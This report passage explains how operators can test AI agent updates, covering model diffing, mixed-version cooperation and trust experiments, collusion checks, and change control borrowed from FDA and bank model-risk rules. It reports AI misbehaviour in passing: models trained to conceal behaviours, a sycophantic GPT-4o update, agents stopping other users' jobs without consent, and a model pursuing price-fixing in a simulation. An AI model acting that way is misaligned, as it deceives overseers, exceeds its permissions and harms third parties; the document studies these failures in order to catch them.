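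Most of the features that the crosscoder lists as exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic notes that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates. In an artificial test with known answers, the three-list design found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they consider missing a dangerous feature worse than checking a harmless one. Someone still has to check the candidates, and the results vary between training runs. The party feature appeared in all five runs, but the American one appeared in only four.

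Model updates may be especially difficult for this method. Many updates are further-trained copies of the previous model, and in preliminary experiments the method struggled to compare such pairs. Earlier work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, found that the "exclusive" features of two models tended to be almost equal in number and to respond to similar text, which suggests that many were not exclusive. Another method in the same series tracks features through successive stages of training. It separates the effects of new data from the effects of changes in the model, but it requires the training data, which providers rarely share.

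Other methods compare two models' internal activity or the probabilities they give to each token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves signs of it in the model's internal activity. *Diff Mining* (2026) found similar signs in token probabilities, even on unrelated text and when the replies look unchanged. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on 56 models that researchers had trained to conceal a behaviour. The method that compared weights worked well on only some of the models, and the one that used token probabilities did about as well. These studies mostly concern narrow, deliberate changes, whereas a provider's update usually changes many things at once.

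Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked them to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study examined single models rather than pairs, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from comparing the internals of two models.

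### What an operator with a paid interface can use

Most operators of closed models can see replies but not weights or internal activity. They may also lose access to the old version, which is a problem for diffing agents because they invent new prompts that both versions need to answer. A method with fixed prompts can use stored replies from the old version instead.

| Method | What it requires | Usable on a closed model? |
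|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Stored replies to fixed prompts | Yes |
| Fingerprints from 800 short requests | Stored replies to fixed prompts | Yes |
| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | Only where the provider allows both |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights | No |
| Diffing with fixed prompts | Replies from both versions | Yes, including stored replies |
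| Diffing agent | Live access to both versions | Until the old version is withdrawn |
| Comparison of token probabilities | Probabilities from both versions | Only where the provider supplies them |
| Crosscoder | Internal activity of both versions | No |

No published study appears to use diffing to look for changes in cooperation, trust or fairness. Affonso found such changes with fixed games, and notes that no current deployment framework tracks whether a model's strategic behaviour stays stable. The closest suggestion comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who write that diffing could hypothetically have caught the sycophancy in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release, but they didn't test this.

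Before the next update, the purchasing agent's operator could try diffing with fixed prompts. It would need about 1,500 recorded supplier messages, each with enough history to show how the supplier had behaved. The old and new versions of the agent would each reply to every message. A language model would propose differences between the versions based on 1,000 pairs of replies, and a judge that didn't know which version wrote which reply would check those proposals on the other 500. As with the other tests, the operator should first run the procedure on two sets of replies from the old version.

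Suppose one remaining hypothesis is that the new version asks for written proof before it accepts an apology. The operator could then write a scenario in which some suppliers attach proof and others don't, and run it often enough on both versions to measure the change.

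## Testing the updated agent with other agents and people

An updated agent can pass every scenario when tested alone and still disrupt a working arrangement, because its partners have adapted to the old version and seldom get a new model on the same day. For example, the manufacturer might run a copy of the purchasing agent at each of its north and south plants. The two agents divide one foundry's limited output of castings each month. Each can order what its plant needs (cooperate) or extra as a precaution (defect). The north plant updates its agent in March and the south plant in May.

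### Replacing one of two agents

Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far. Over ten months each plant earns 30 points. The update then makes the north agent always defect. It earns 5 points in the first month, the south agent retaliates in the second, and both earn 1 point a month from then on. After ten months the north plant has 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and the south plant has 9.

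With the new agent, the north plant earns 14 points instead of 30, and the two plants' combined total falls from 60 to 23. A test that compares an agent's score with its partner's would still record an improvement, because the new agent beats its partner by five points and the old one tied. To see the loss, the operator has to compare the plant's points with what the old agent earned from the same partner.

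When the south plant updates too, each plant earns 10 points over ten months. That is one more than the south plant earned with its old agent, so its own comparison also shows an improvement. Neither plant can then restore cooperation alone, because a plant that went back to tit-for-tat would earn only 9. Even if both went back, two tit-for-tat agents that remembered last month's defections would keep defecting until someone reset them.

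Scoring an agent against its partners is misleading in groups as well. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a ten-round game in which six players start with 40 units each. Every round, each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the total ends below 120, everyone may lose what they have kept. Unless that loss is certain, a player who contributes less can expect to earn more than one who contributes more, whether or not the group reaches the target. The researchers simulated players switching to models that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, this favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. With a 90% risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

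### Partners that remember the old version

A partner's trust in the old version affects what happens after an update. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. In each game, a team had to solve puzzles to find a password. Each check cost a coin, and an agent that proposed a wrong password was eliminated. Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game when it had no memory of earlier games, but 1.3 when it remembered a teammate who had always been right. Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%, while the two smaller ones cut them much less.

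A supplier's agent that has learned to rely on the factory's forecasts may likewise stop checking them, so it could miss the first bad forecasts after an update. Once it notices them, its loss of trust may last. Chen found that trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and that two failures close together damaged it more than two far apart. With consecutive early failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate, compared with 24% when the failures were spread out. An update could easily cause a cluster of failures, because every affected decision changes on the same day. Rolling back the update would then restore the agent's behaviour sooner than its partners' trust. Chen scripted the failures and did not replace a model, so this claim about rolling back is an inference.

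To test for this, the operator can have a partner interact with the old version for ten rounds, then switch to the new version without telling the partner and run ten more. In a control run, the operator switches to a fresh copy of the old version instead, which shows whether the interruption alone changes anything. The partner has to keep its memory throughout. Simple scripted partners are unsuitable because they don't build trust.

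### A mixed-version test

A mixed-version test runs every combination of old and new agents that could occur, and pairs each version with outside partners. In the table, the old version plays tit-for-tat and the new one always defects. Points cover ten rounds and are listed in the same order as the players in each pairing.

| Pairing | Points | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 30, 30 | The arrangement the operator wants to preserve |
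| Old with new | 9, 14 | What happens while only one agent has been updated |
| New with new | 10, 10 | The arrangement after both updates |
| Old with an outside partner that always cooperates | 30, 30 | How the old version treats a generous supplier |
| New with the same outside partner | 50, 0 | How the new version treats that supplier |

An agent scores highest by exploiting a partner that never retaliates. An operator that tested only with such partners would conclude that the update was excellent. The outside partners therefore need to include some that retaliate and some that can stop trading.

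The number of cells grows quickly as versions and partners are added. Two versions in interchangeable roles need three pairings, and five kinds of outside partner add ten more. At 420 independent decisions per cell, these 13 cells need 5,460 decisions. A third version raises the total to 21 cells. In a group of six, there are seven ways to divide the seats between two versions and 28 ways to divide them among three. Huynh and colleagues tested ten pairs of models with five mixed splits and three levels of risk, which made 150 cells and required 1,500 games at only ten games per cell.

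An operator can't test every combination of agents and people, so it should begin with those that will occur in use. During a staged release, for example, old and new agents may work side by side for weeks.

The experiment by Huynh and colleagues is close to a mixed-version test, although its models come from different providers. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game by paying 2 units each per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which would leave the pool at 118 instead of 120. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 paid slightly more than their share, so they could still reach the target after the same replacement. The two plants should therefore be tested both in months when the foundry has just enough castings and in months when it has some to spare.

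An unchanged agent can also behave differently when its partners change. GPT-5.6 Luna paid about 20 units in a group of its own copies at most levels of risk, but 10.5 when grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which overpaid. If the south agent cooperates less after the north plant's update, the operator should first look for the cause in the north agent.

Mixed groups don't always do badly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. In preliminary results, teams with one Grok 3 Mini player and one to four o4-mini players scored between these averages. The difference may come from the games, because a team with a slightly weaker Hanabi player loses some points, while a group can lose everything if one payment into the pool is missed.

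*TeamTR* (2026) describes replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, a model from the same family, in a team that shares a conversation. Although the models were related, differences in their default instructions and reasoning formats could disrupt the team. The researchers made these settings identical, then trained the new model on 500 situations from the old team until its replies were close enough to the old model's. An operator that can't train its model can still check these settings and collect situations from the old team to test the new model.

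### From pairs to hundreds of agents

A foundry may have sixty customers, each with its own agent, and results from two plants may not apply to a group that large. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made large groups practical to simulate by having models write their strategies as computer code. Six models each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for each of three games. One was a public goods game, one required half the group to contribute, and one involved a shared resource, such as a fishery, that players could exhaust. Groups ranged from 4 to 256 players.

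The more recent models tended to produce worse collective outcomes than the older ones when agents put their own gain first. In the shared-resource game, groups using strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most of the strategies were collective. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better under the same conditions.

The comparison was between models from different companies, which also differed in size and in whether they reasoned before answering, rather than between successive versions of one model. Mistral's exploitative strategies hardly differed from its collective ones, so its advantage may come partly from failing to follow a selfish instruction. This matters to the purchasing agent's operator, since an instruction to "negotiate hard" may have done little harm only because the old model largely ignored it.

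Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever models and attitudes earned the most. In the shared-resource game, a collective attitude was the most common at the end of all 100 simulations with groups of four, while an exploitative attitude was the most common at the end of all 100 with groups of 64. The final outcomes achieved 73% of the possible gain in welfare in the small groups and 5% in the large ones. In the other two games, exploitation prevailed at both group sizes.

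These results look very different from those of Zúñiga Bolívar, whose populations of 12 mostly ended up cooperative. He suggests that population size or the way successful strategies spread might explain the difference. But Willis and colleagues had 512 users in every simulation and changed only the size of the groups that played together. Zúñiga Bolívar's players met in pairs, where retaliation affects only the player who defected, while in a group of 64 it affects everyone. In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute also shrinks as groups grow, since each unit contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

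Population size had a different effect in the simulations by Huynh and colleagues. With groups kept at six, raising the population from 6 to 30 favoured the model that contributed its exact share, at moderate and high risk. The number of agents sharing a resource therefore seems to matter more than the total number of agents. To test sixty foundry customers, the operator could have both versions write a few hundred ordering policies as code, then simulate groups of sixty with different mixtures of the two versions' policies. These policies can't exchange messages, so the operator would still need some smaller tests with live agents.

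### Teams with one goal and agents with different users

The purchasing agent may become a team, with one agent negotiating, another checking invoices and a third planning deliveries. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs low, but the data made it impossible to do both.

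The teams' programs caught about 5 percentage points fewer cases than the single agents' programs with Claude Opus 4.1, and 35 points fewer with Opus 4.6. An operator that upgraded a team after testing only one agent would have missed this increase. Testing on one task is not enough either, because Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task, 59 points, but the smallest, 3 points, on the task of building a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

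Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

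Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. A lead without the specification helped less consistently, and its effect varied between models. An operator that uses such a lead therefore has to retest it after every update. The test should cover the whole team and record whether any agent checks the complete order, notices a planted error and corrects it.

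*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of using agents when several users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either each user had a separate agent, or a single coordinator acted for everyone. On the computing budget, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

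The coordinator would be a useful control in a regression test. Suppose it achieves 65% with both the old and the new version, but separate agents fall from 45% to 30%. The new version can evidently still do the work, so the likely problem is how its copies interact.

The group's result isn't enough to measure on its own, however. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. If the north agent cancelled the south plant's orders, total output might rise, but people at the south plant would still have reason to complain.

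Agents can also fail by acting before they have read a relevant message. In group bookings and food orders, one user's special request had been sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but the agent had the message in view when it placed the order in only 47–67%. A test in which every message arrives instantly would miss this fault. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent place the order fixed 47%, although lead agents had helped with the computing budget, so a remedy that works for one shared resource may not work for another.

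Such tests take a lot of compute. One run of the 74 scenarios in the team's benchmark, with separate Opus 5 agents, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. An operator could use games that need little compute to find the worrying combinations of versions, then run full simulations only on those.

### People who work with the agent

People may see no sign that the model has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Claude Sonnet 5. The model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training knowledge, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer and its average rating of proposed reforms fell from 3.67 to 3.41. This suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. Someone using the chat interface could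 have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

People who know about an update tend to assume that it helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had participants correct a simple game-playing agent and then judge its updated version. Participants tended to believe their feedback had improved the agent, even though most had been told that updates could make it worse. They judged more accurately when they saw both versions side by side in a situation where the two differed most. A human buyer at the factory may be less biased because they haven't trained the agent, but the paper also cites research in which users kept trusting systems after updates that reduced performance.

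People's trust in the old agent and their habits of checking its work can therefore carry over to the new one when they shouldn't. Suppose the old purchasing agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 orders, 45 of them in currency conversions. The human buyer has learned to check conversions, so only five errors get through. The new agent makes 30 errors, six in conversions and 24 in discounts, which the buyer doesn't check. Although the new agent is more accurate, almost five times as many errors now get past the buyer.

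*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) cites evidence that updates disrupted people's understanding of when to rely on a system. The joint performance of people and machine dropped sharply, then recovered as people relearned this. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and suggests that a new model may prompt users to explore again. But these people had chosen to switch, whereas a buyer who doesn't know about an update has no reason to explore.

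Before release, the operator can give experienced buyers a mixture of orders from both versions, with some planted errors, and count how many they catch. It can then show them the cases where the versions' decisions differed most. This should teach them more about what to check than a notice that the model is new.

### When sellers cooperate too well

More cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. Suppose two suppliers' selling agents compete for a factory's order of 1,000 castings, which cost €90 each to make. If both quote €106 and share the order, each supplier earns €8,000. A supplier that undercuts the other at €104 wins the whole order and earns €14,000. If both quote €92, each earns €1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping the price high. Two tit-for-tat sellers would stay at €106 and get a perfect score on a test that measured only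 cooperation between them, but the factory would pay €14,000 more per order than at €92.

Affonso cites research in which simpler pricing programs learned by trial and error to collude, without being told to. More recently, Claude Fable 5 pursued price-fixing in Andon Labs' simulated business. Neither result shows that a version which cooperates more in games will also collude more, so the operator of a selling agent has to test for collusion directly. It can run two copies of the old version, two of the new, and one of each as competing sellers, and record what the buyer pays. It should also have one seller cut its price for a single round. If the other retaliates and both then return to the high price, the threat of retaliation may be what keeps the price high.

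The factory can't run these tests on its suppliers' agents, but it can watch for quotes that start rising together after a model update. It also has to make sure its own agent doesn't help the suppliers' agents keep prices high. Rule F2 in its specification forbids revealing one supplier's prices to another, since doing so would show each seller whether its rival had kept the price high.

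## Change control in banking and medical devices

After testing an update, an operator still has to decide who may approve it, on what evidence, and what to do if a fault appears later. Banks and medical device makers have procedures for these decisions, known as change control, because a change to a lending model or a heart monitor can do serious harm. A factory that runs a purchasing agent doesn't have to follow those procedures, but it can use the same method.

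Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, and its supplier stops producing the pressure sensor inside them. The company first classifies the change by how serious it is. Replacing the sensor is serious because the pump relies on it to detect a blocked line, while changing the casing's colour is not. Engineers then work out what could go wrong and test the new sensor against limits they wrote down beforehand. Someone outside the design team approves the results. The company records which sensor each pump contains and keeps a stock of the old sensors in case the new ones fail in use.

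An operator whose provider retires a model is in much the same position, except that it can't keep a stock of the old model.

### Medical devices: approval before the change

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another application, called a marketing submission, which is slow for a company that wants to retrain its software several times a year. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes how a company can instead submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make those changes without applying again.

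The FDA first described such plans, which are optional, in 2019. Congress later wrote them into law for all kinds of devices, with or without AI. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained the version of the guidance issued a month earlier. Both versions call for the same three parts.

The plan for a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans would have three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, such as retraining the program to read scans from two more makes of scanner, and the performance the company expects afterwards. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce each change, with methods and measures for every item in the description. In the third, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes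 together, since training on new scanners could make the program worse at reading scans from the old ones. It also explains how the tests in the protocol reduce those risks.

The impact assessment should help show that the changed device will remain as safe and effective as the unchanged version. A non-inferiority test serves the same purpose.

### Changes that fall outside the plan

Before using a plan, the company checks that the plan describes the change, and that it made the change by the methods in the protocol and met its performance targets. If so, it documents the change and its analysis in its own quality records and goes ahead. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and these usually require a new submission. A planned retraining that misses its target is therefore outside the plan, just like an unforeseen change.

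The company also can't make a failed change pass by lowering the target, because the FDA generally has to review changes to the plan too. A plan covers only the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. If the company makes some other significant change, it has to submit the modified device and establish the plan again. Changes too minor to need a submission don't belong in a plan.

Another rule limits gradual drift. Under the FDA's 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan. The purchasing agent's operator needs the same rule to stop small changes from adding up over several updates.

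### An entry for the purchasing agent

The table adapts the FDA's format to the purchasing agent's rule on forgiving a first short delivery (M3 in its specification). The figures are invented for illustration, and the FDA has no role in purchasing.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Forgiveness after a first short delivery, plan version 1.0 |
| Approved behaviour | The agent waives 80% of claims when the supplier reported the shortage |
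| Planned change | Replace the pinned model with a newer pinned version from the same provider, leaving the instructions, tools and control program as they are |
| Protocol | Run 1,100 independent cases on each version, in random order, and score the decisions entered in the ordering system |
| Acceptance | The 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +10 points |
| Comparison | The version approved with this plan, using its stored decisions once the provider has retired it |
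| Impact if the agent forgives more | At +10 points, about 20 more waived claims a year, worth €8,000 |
| Impact if it forgives less | Suppliers report fewer problems, and one missed warning could stop a production line |
| Combined impact | Check the waiver rate for third short deliveries too, because a general rise in leniency would affect both |
| Approval | The production planner and a reviewer from outside the team making the change |
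| Outside the plan | A new provider, a new buying policy, authority to settle larger claims, or a result that misses the acceptance range |

With 1,100 cases per version, the confidence interval extends about three points either side of the measured change, so the update passes if that change is between roughly −2 and +7 points. A version whose true rate had fallen by three points would be acceptable under M3 but would fail this test about seven times in ten. The operator could run more cases, but the protocol should state in advance how many more and how the team will analyse them. Otherwise, an engineer could keep adding cases until the update passed.

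"Planned change" is the weakest row in the table. A device company knows what it intends to retrain and why, so it can describe each change and predict the effect. The factory can name the new model version but doesn't know what the provider altered, or whether the provider meant to affect how the model negotiates. In its impact assessment, the factory can estimate the cost of the model becoming more or less forgiving, but not which is more likely, so it has to rely on the tests for almost all of its protection.

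The FDA's approach still saves work because the planner and the outside reviewer can argue about the margin once, before anyone has seen results. After that, an update that meets the plan needs only a check that the team followed the plan.

### Banks: validation and effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as the chance that a borrower will stop repaying. For 15 years, US regulators' main guidance on such models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Fed issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

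The regulators advise banks to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. Complexity is separate and contributes to a model's inherent risk. A simple model behind a large share of a bank's loans can therefore need more scrutiny than a complicated one in a minor role. Banks should also consider the risks from several models depending on the same data, assumptions or methods. The factory's equivalent is a single model serving the purchasing agents at both plants, the invoice checker and the judge that scores their emails. If they all follow the provider's newest version, one update could change the agents and the judge on the same day.

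Validation tests whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. One component, the review of conceptual soundness, covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Where the theory is hard to assess, a bank may learn more by comparing the model with other models, much as an AI agent's operator can run old and new versions side by side. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank should ask whether to adjust or replace the model.

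Ongoing monitoring, the third component, checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. SR 26-2 mainly addresses a model that stays the same while its surroundings change. A model update is closer to the reverse, since the model itself changes, but the operator has to watch for both kinds of change.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes this impossible, the regulators advise them to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The factory could do the same if its provider retired the old model before testing was complete. It might let the new version place routine orders but have a person decide every disputed delivery.

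SR 26-2 also recommends "effective challenge", critical review by objective experts. The reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get something changed. A junior analyst who reports to the purchasing manager might spot that the new agent treats small suppliers harshly, but lacks the independence and standing to stop the release. An outside consultant is independent but may not know much about the factory's suppliers. The regulators care more about the rigour of the review than about the reviewers' position in the organisation, though they warn of conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them.

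They also describe a model inventory, a list with enough information about each model to understand its risks. For AI agents, this list could include the exact model version, whether the identifier is pinned, the retirement date and what the service is set to do on that date. The factory would then know which agents a retirement notice affects.

### Models from vendors

Many banks buy models from vendors that may keep their code, data and methods secret, so they face some of the same difficulties as an operator that rents a language model. The Federal Reserve and the other two regulators say the same principles still apply. The bank, or someone it hires, should validate the vendor's product, learn what it can about the design and development data, and keep checking that the product is accurate and fit for its purpose.

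The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main changes from the 2011 guidance. This may help a bank that buys a credit-scoring model that rarely changes, but it helps less with a language model that the vendor replaces every few months, because what the bank knows about the old version's design may not apply to the new one. Behavioural tests are easier to repeat on each new version, as long as the bank knows that the model has changed.

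### Outside the scope of SR 26-2

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices become unsafe or unsound.

A footnote excludes generative AI (systems such as language models, which produce text or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. Under the guidance, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for them. The guidance also defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than an agent that settles disputes by email. The OCC said in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including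 these two kinds. In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported that supervisors were gathering information and relying on existing frameworks instead of writing rules for AI.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing the old framework, which fitted language models badly, but criticises the regulators for not replacing it. It expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and monitor generative AI and who provides effective challenge. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although regulators called it guidance. Banks therefore have some reason to treat "not enforceable" with caution.

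### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin introducing a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities, not for machines that surpass people. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers other models.

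James M. Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A footnote discloses that AI helped write the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks, and the agency doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, but they shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), mostly lists things a bank "may" do, though the firm considers the framework a useful guide to what examiners might ask.

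The OCC's most useful idea for agents is that risk depends more on what a system can do and how closely people oversee it than on how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent needs stricter tests if it can waive claims itself than if it only recommends a decision to a buyer. If an agent's permissions are broad, a model update can be high-risk even when it leaves them unchanged.

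The framework lets a bank vary the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing according to how material the use of AI is. It sets no pass rate or number of runs. Whenever a material change occurs, the bank may reassess the use and document again what the system is for, what it may do and when someone should suspend it. The bank would have to judge whether a new model version was a material change. If it looked only at the agent's stated purpose and permissions, most model updates would seem immaterial.

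The part on monitoring is better suited to social behaviour. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may set measures and thresholds according to the system's autonomy, expected variability and rate of change, and may track both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The purchasing agent's specification includes both kinds of measure, because it covers how often the agent forgives and whether it makes a false statement about stock, which is a rare event.

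Third-party and vendor risk is one of the framework's 16 components. Under the framework, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to "third-party or continuously updated models", and may review its privacy arrangements when the model or provider changes. Neither measure gives the bank a right to advance notice of model changes, which it would have to obtain in its contract with the provider.

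Seven weeks earlier, on September 16, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had announced its AI Supervisory Framework, a guide for state examiners, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that the framework lists questions, documents and risk tiers examiners may use. It includes generative AI, which federal model-risk guidance leaves out, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026). A bank using an AI agent may therefore face questions about the agent from a state examiner even though SR 26-2 doesn't apply.

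### Planned changes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Buying castings is not on its list of high-risk uses. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change made once the system is on the market that its provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider defined and documented in the original assessment don't count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. The Act as passed applied most of these duties from August 2026, but the European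 Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so a company has to check which date applies to its system.

### Frozen tests and suspension until revalidation

People who work on bank regulation disagree about how well banks' model risk practices suit language models. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that standard validation techniques can't be applied to AI models and that evaluations are the best way to monitor them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* describes the core principles of model risk management, including testing before deployment, monitoring in use and a plan for failures, as a good starting point. The association represents banks, which have an interest in keeping methods they already know.

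The two positions are more compatible than they sound. An operator can't examine the theory behind a rented language model as a bank examines a credit formula, so the Systemic Risk Centre is right about that part of validation. But an eval with a baseline, a margin and an independent reviewer serves much of the same purpose.

In a January 2026 framework for language models in regulated software, Zhou proposes a frozen test suite. If the operator reruns the same cases after every update, the results stay comparable, and nobody can quietly drop a scenario that the new version fails.

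A suite that stays frozen for years will not reflect the factory's new suppliers and changed contracts, and its cases may end up in the data used to train later models. One solution is to freeze a core set and add new cases at fixed dates, running each addition on the approved version while it is still available. Cases added after that version becomes unavailable have no baseline, so they can test only fixed requirements.

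A stricter safeguard is to suspend an agent automatically when its model changes and keep it suspended until someone has revalidated it. With a test suite alone, the agent would keep working with an untested model while people arrange the tests. The control program could compare the model identifier in every reply with the approved one and stop the agent if they differ. This would catch a redirect to another model if the reply names the substitute. It would miss a change made under the same name, so the operator would also need an alarm based on the model's replies.

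Suspension can also cause unnecessary downtime. If a daily check raises three or four false alarms a year and each revalidation takes two days, the factory goes without its purchasing agent for about a week every year. Suspension also doesn't restore the old model. If the new version fails and the provider has retired the old one, the agent stays off until the operator repairs it or finds another model.

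For most operators, suspending only some of the agent's powers makes more sense. After an alarm, the purchasing agent could keep placing orders at agreed prices, which people can easily check, but pass claims and negotiations to a human buyer. A sensible test for each power is how easily its effects can be reversed, which is one of the factors in the OCC's framework. The factory can usually correct a duplicate order for seals the next morning, but an unfair accusation against a long-standing supplier is harder to take back.

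### When the provider controls the change

Change control in medical devices works well partly because one company designs the change, chooses the release date and keeps the old version. An operator that rents its model from a provider often controls none of these.

| Practice | What the operator can do alone | What depends on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the change | Judge the harm the agent could do with its permissions | Notice that the model has changed |
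| Assess the impact | Estimate the cost of a shift in either direction | Information about what changed in training |
| Test against criteria | Set margins and write scenarios in advance | Enough time with both versions available |
| Obtain independent approval | Appoint a reviewer who can block the release | Nothing |
| Keep a record | Store decisions, settings and test results | Identifiers that always refer to the same model |
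| Keep a way back | Hand the work to people or to another tested model | Continued access to the old version |

Independent approval transfers completely to model updates, and setting criteria in advance transfers almost completely. Both require few resources compared with thousands of test runs. Impact assessment transfers only in part. The ability to roll back is the least secure, because it ends on the date the old version is retired, although the retirement notice gives a customer some time to test a replacement. A large bank may be able to negotiate longer notice or extended access, while a small device manufacturer will probably have to accept the standard terms.

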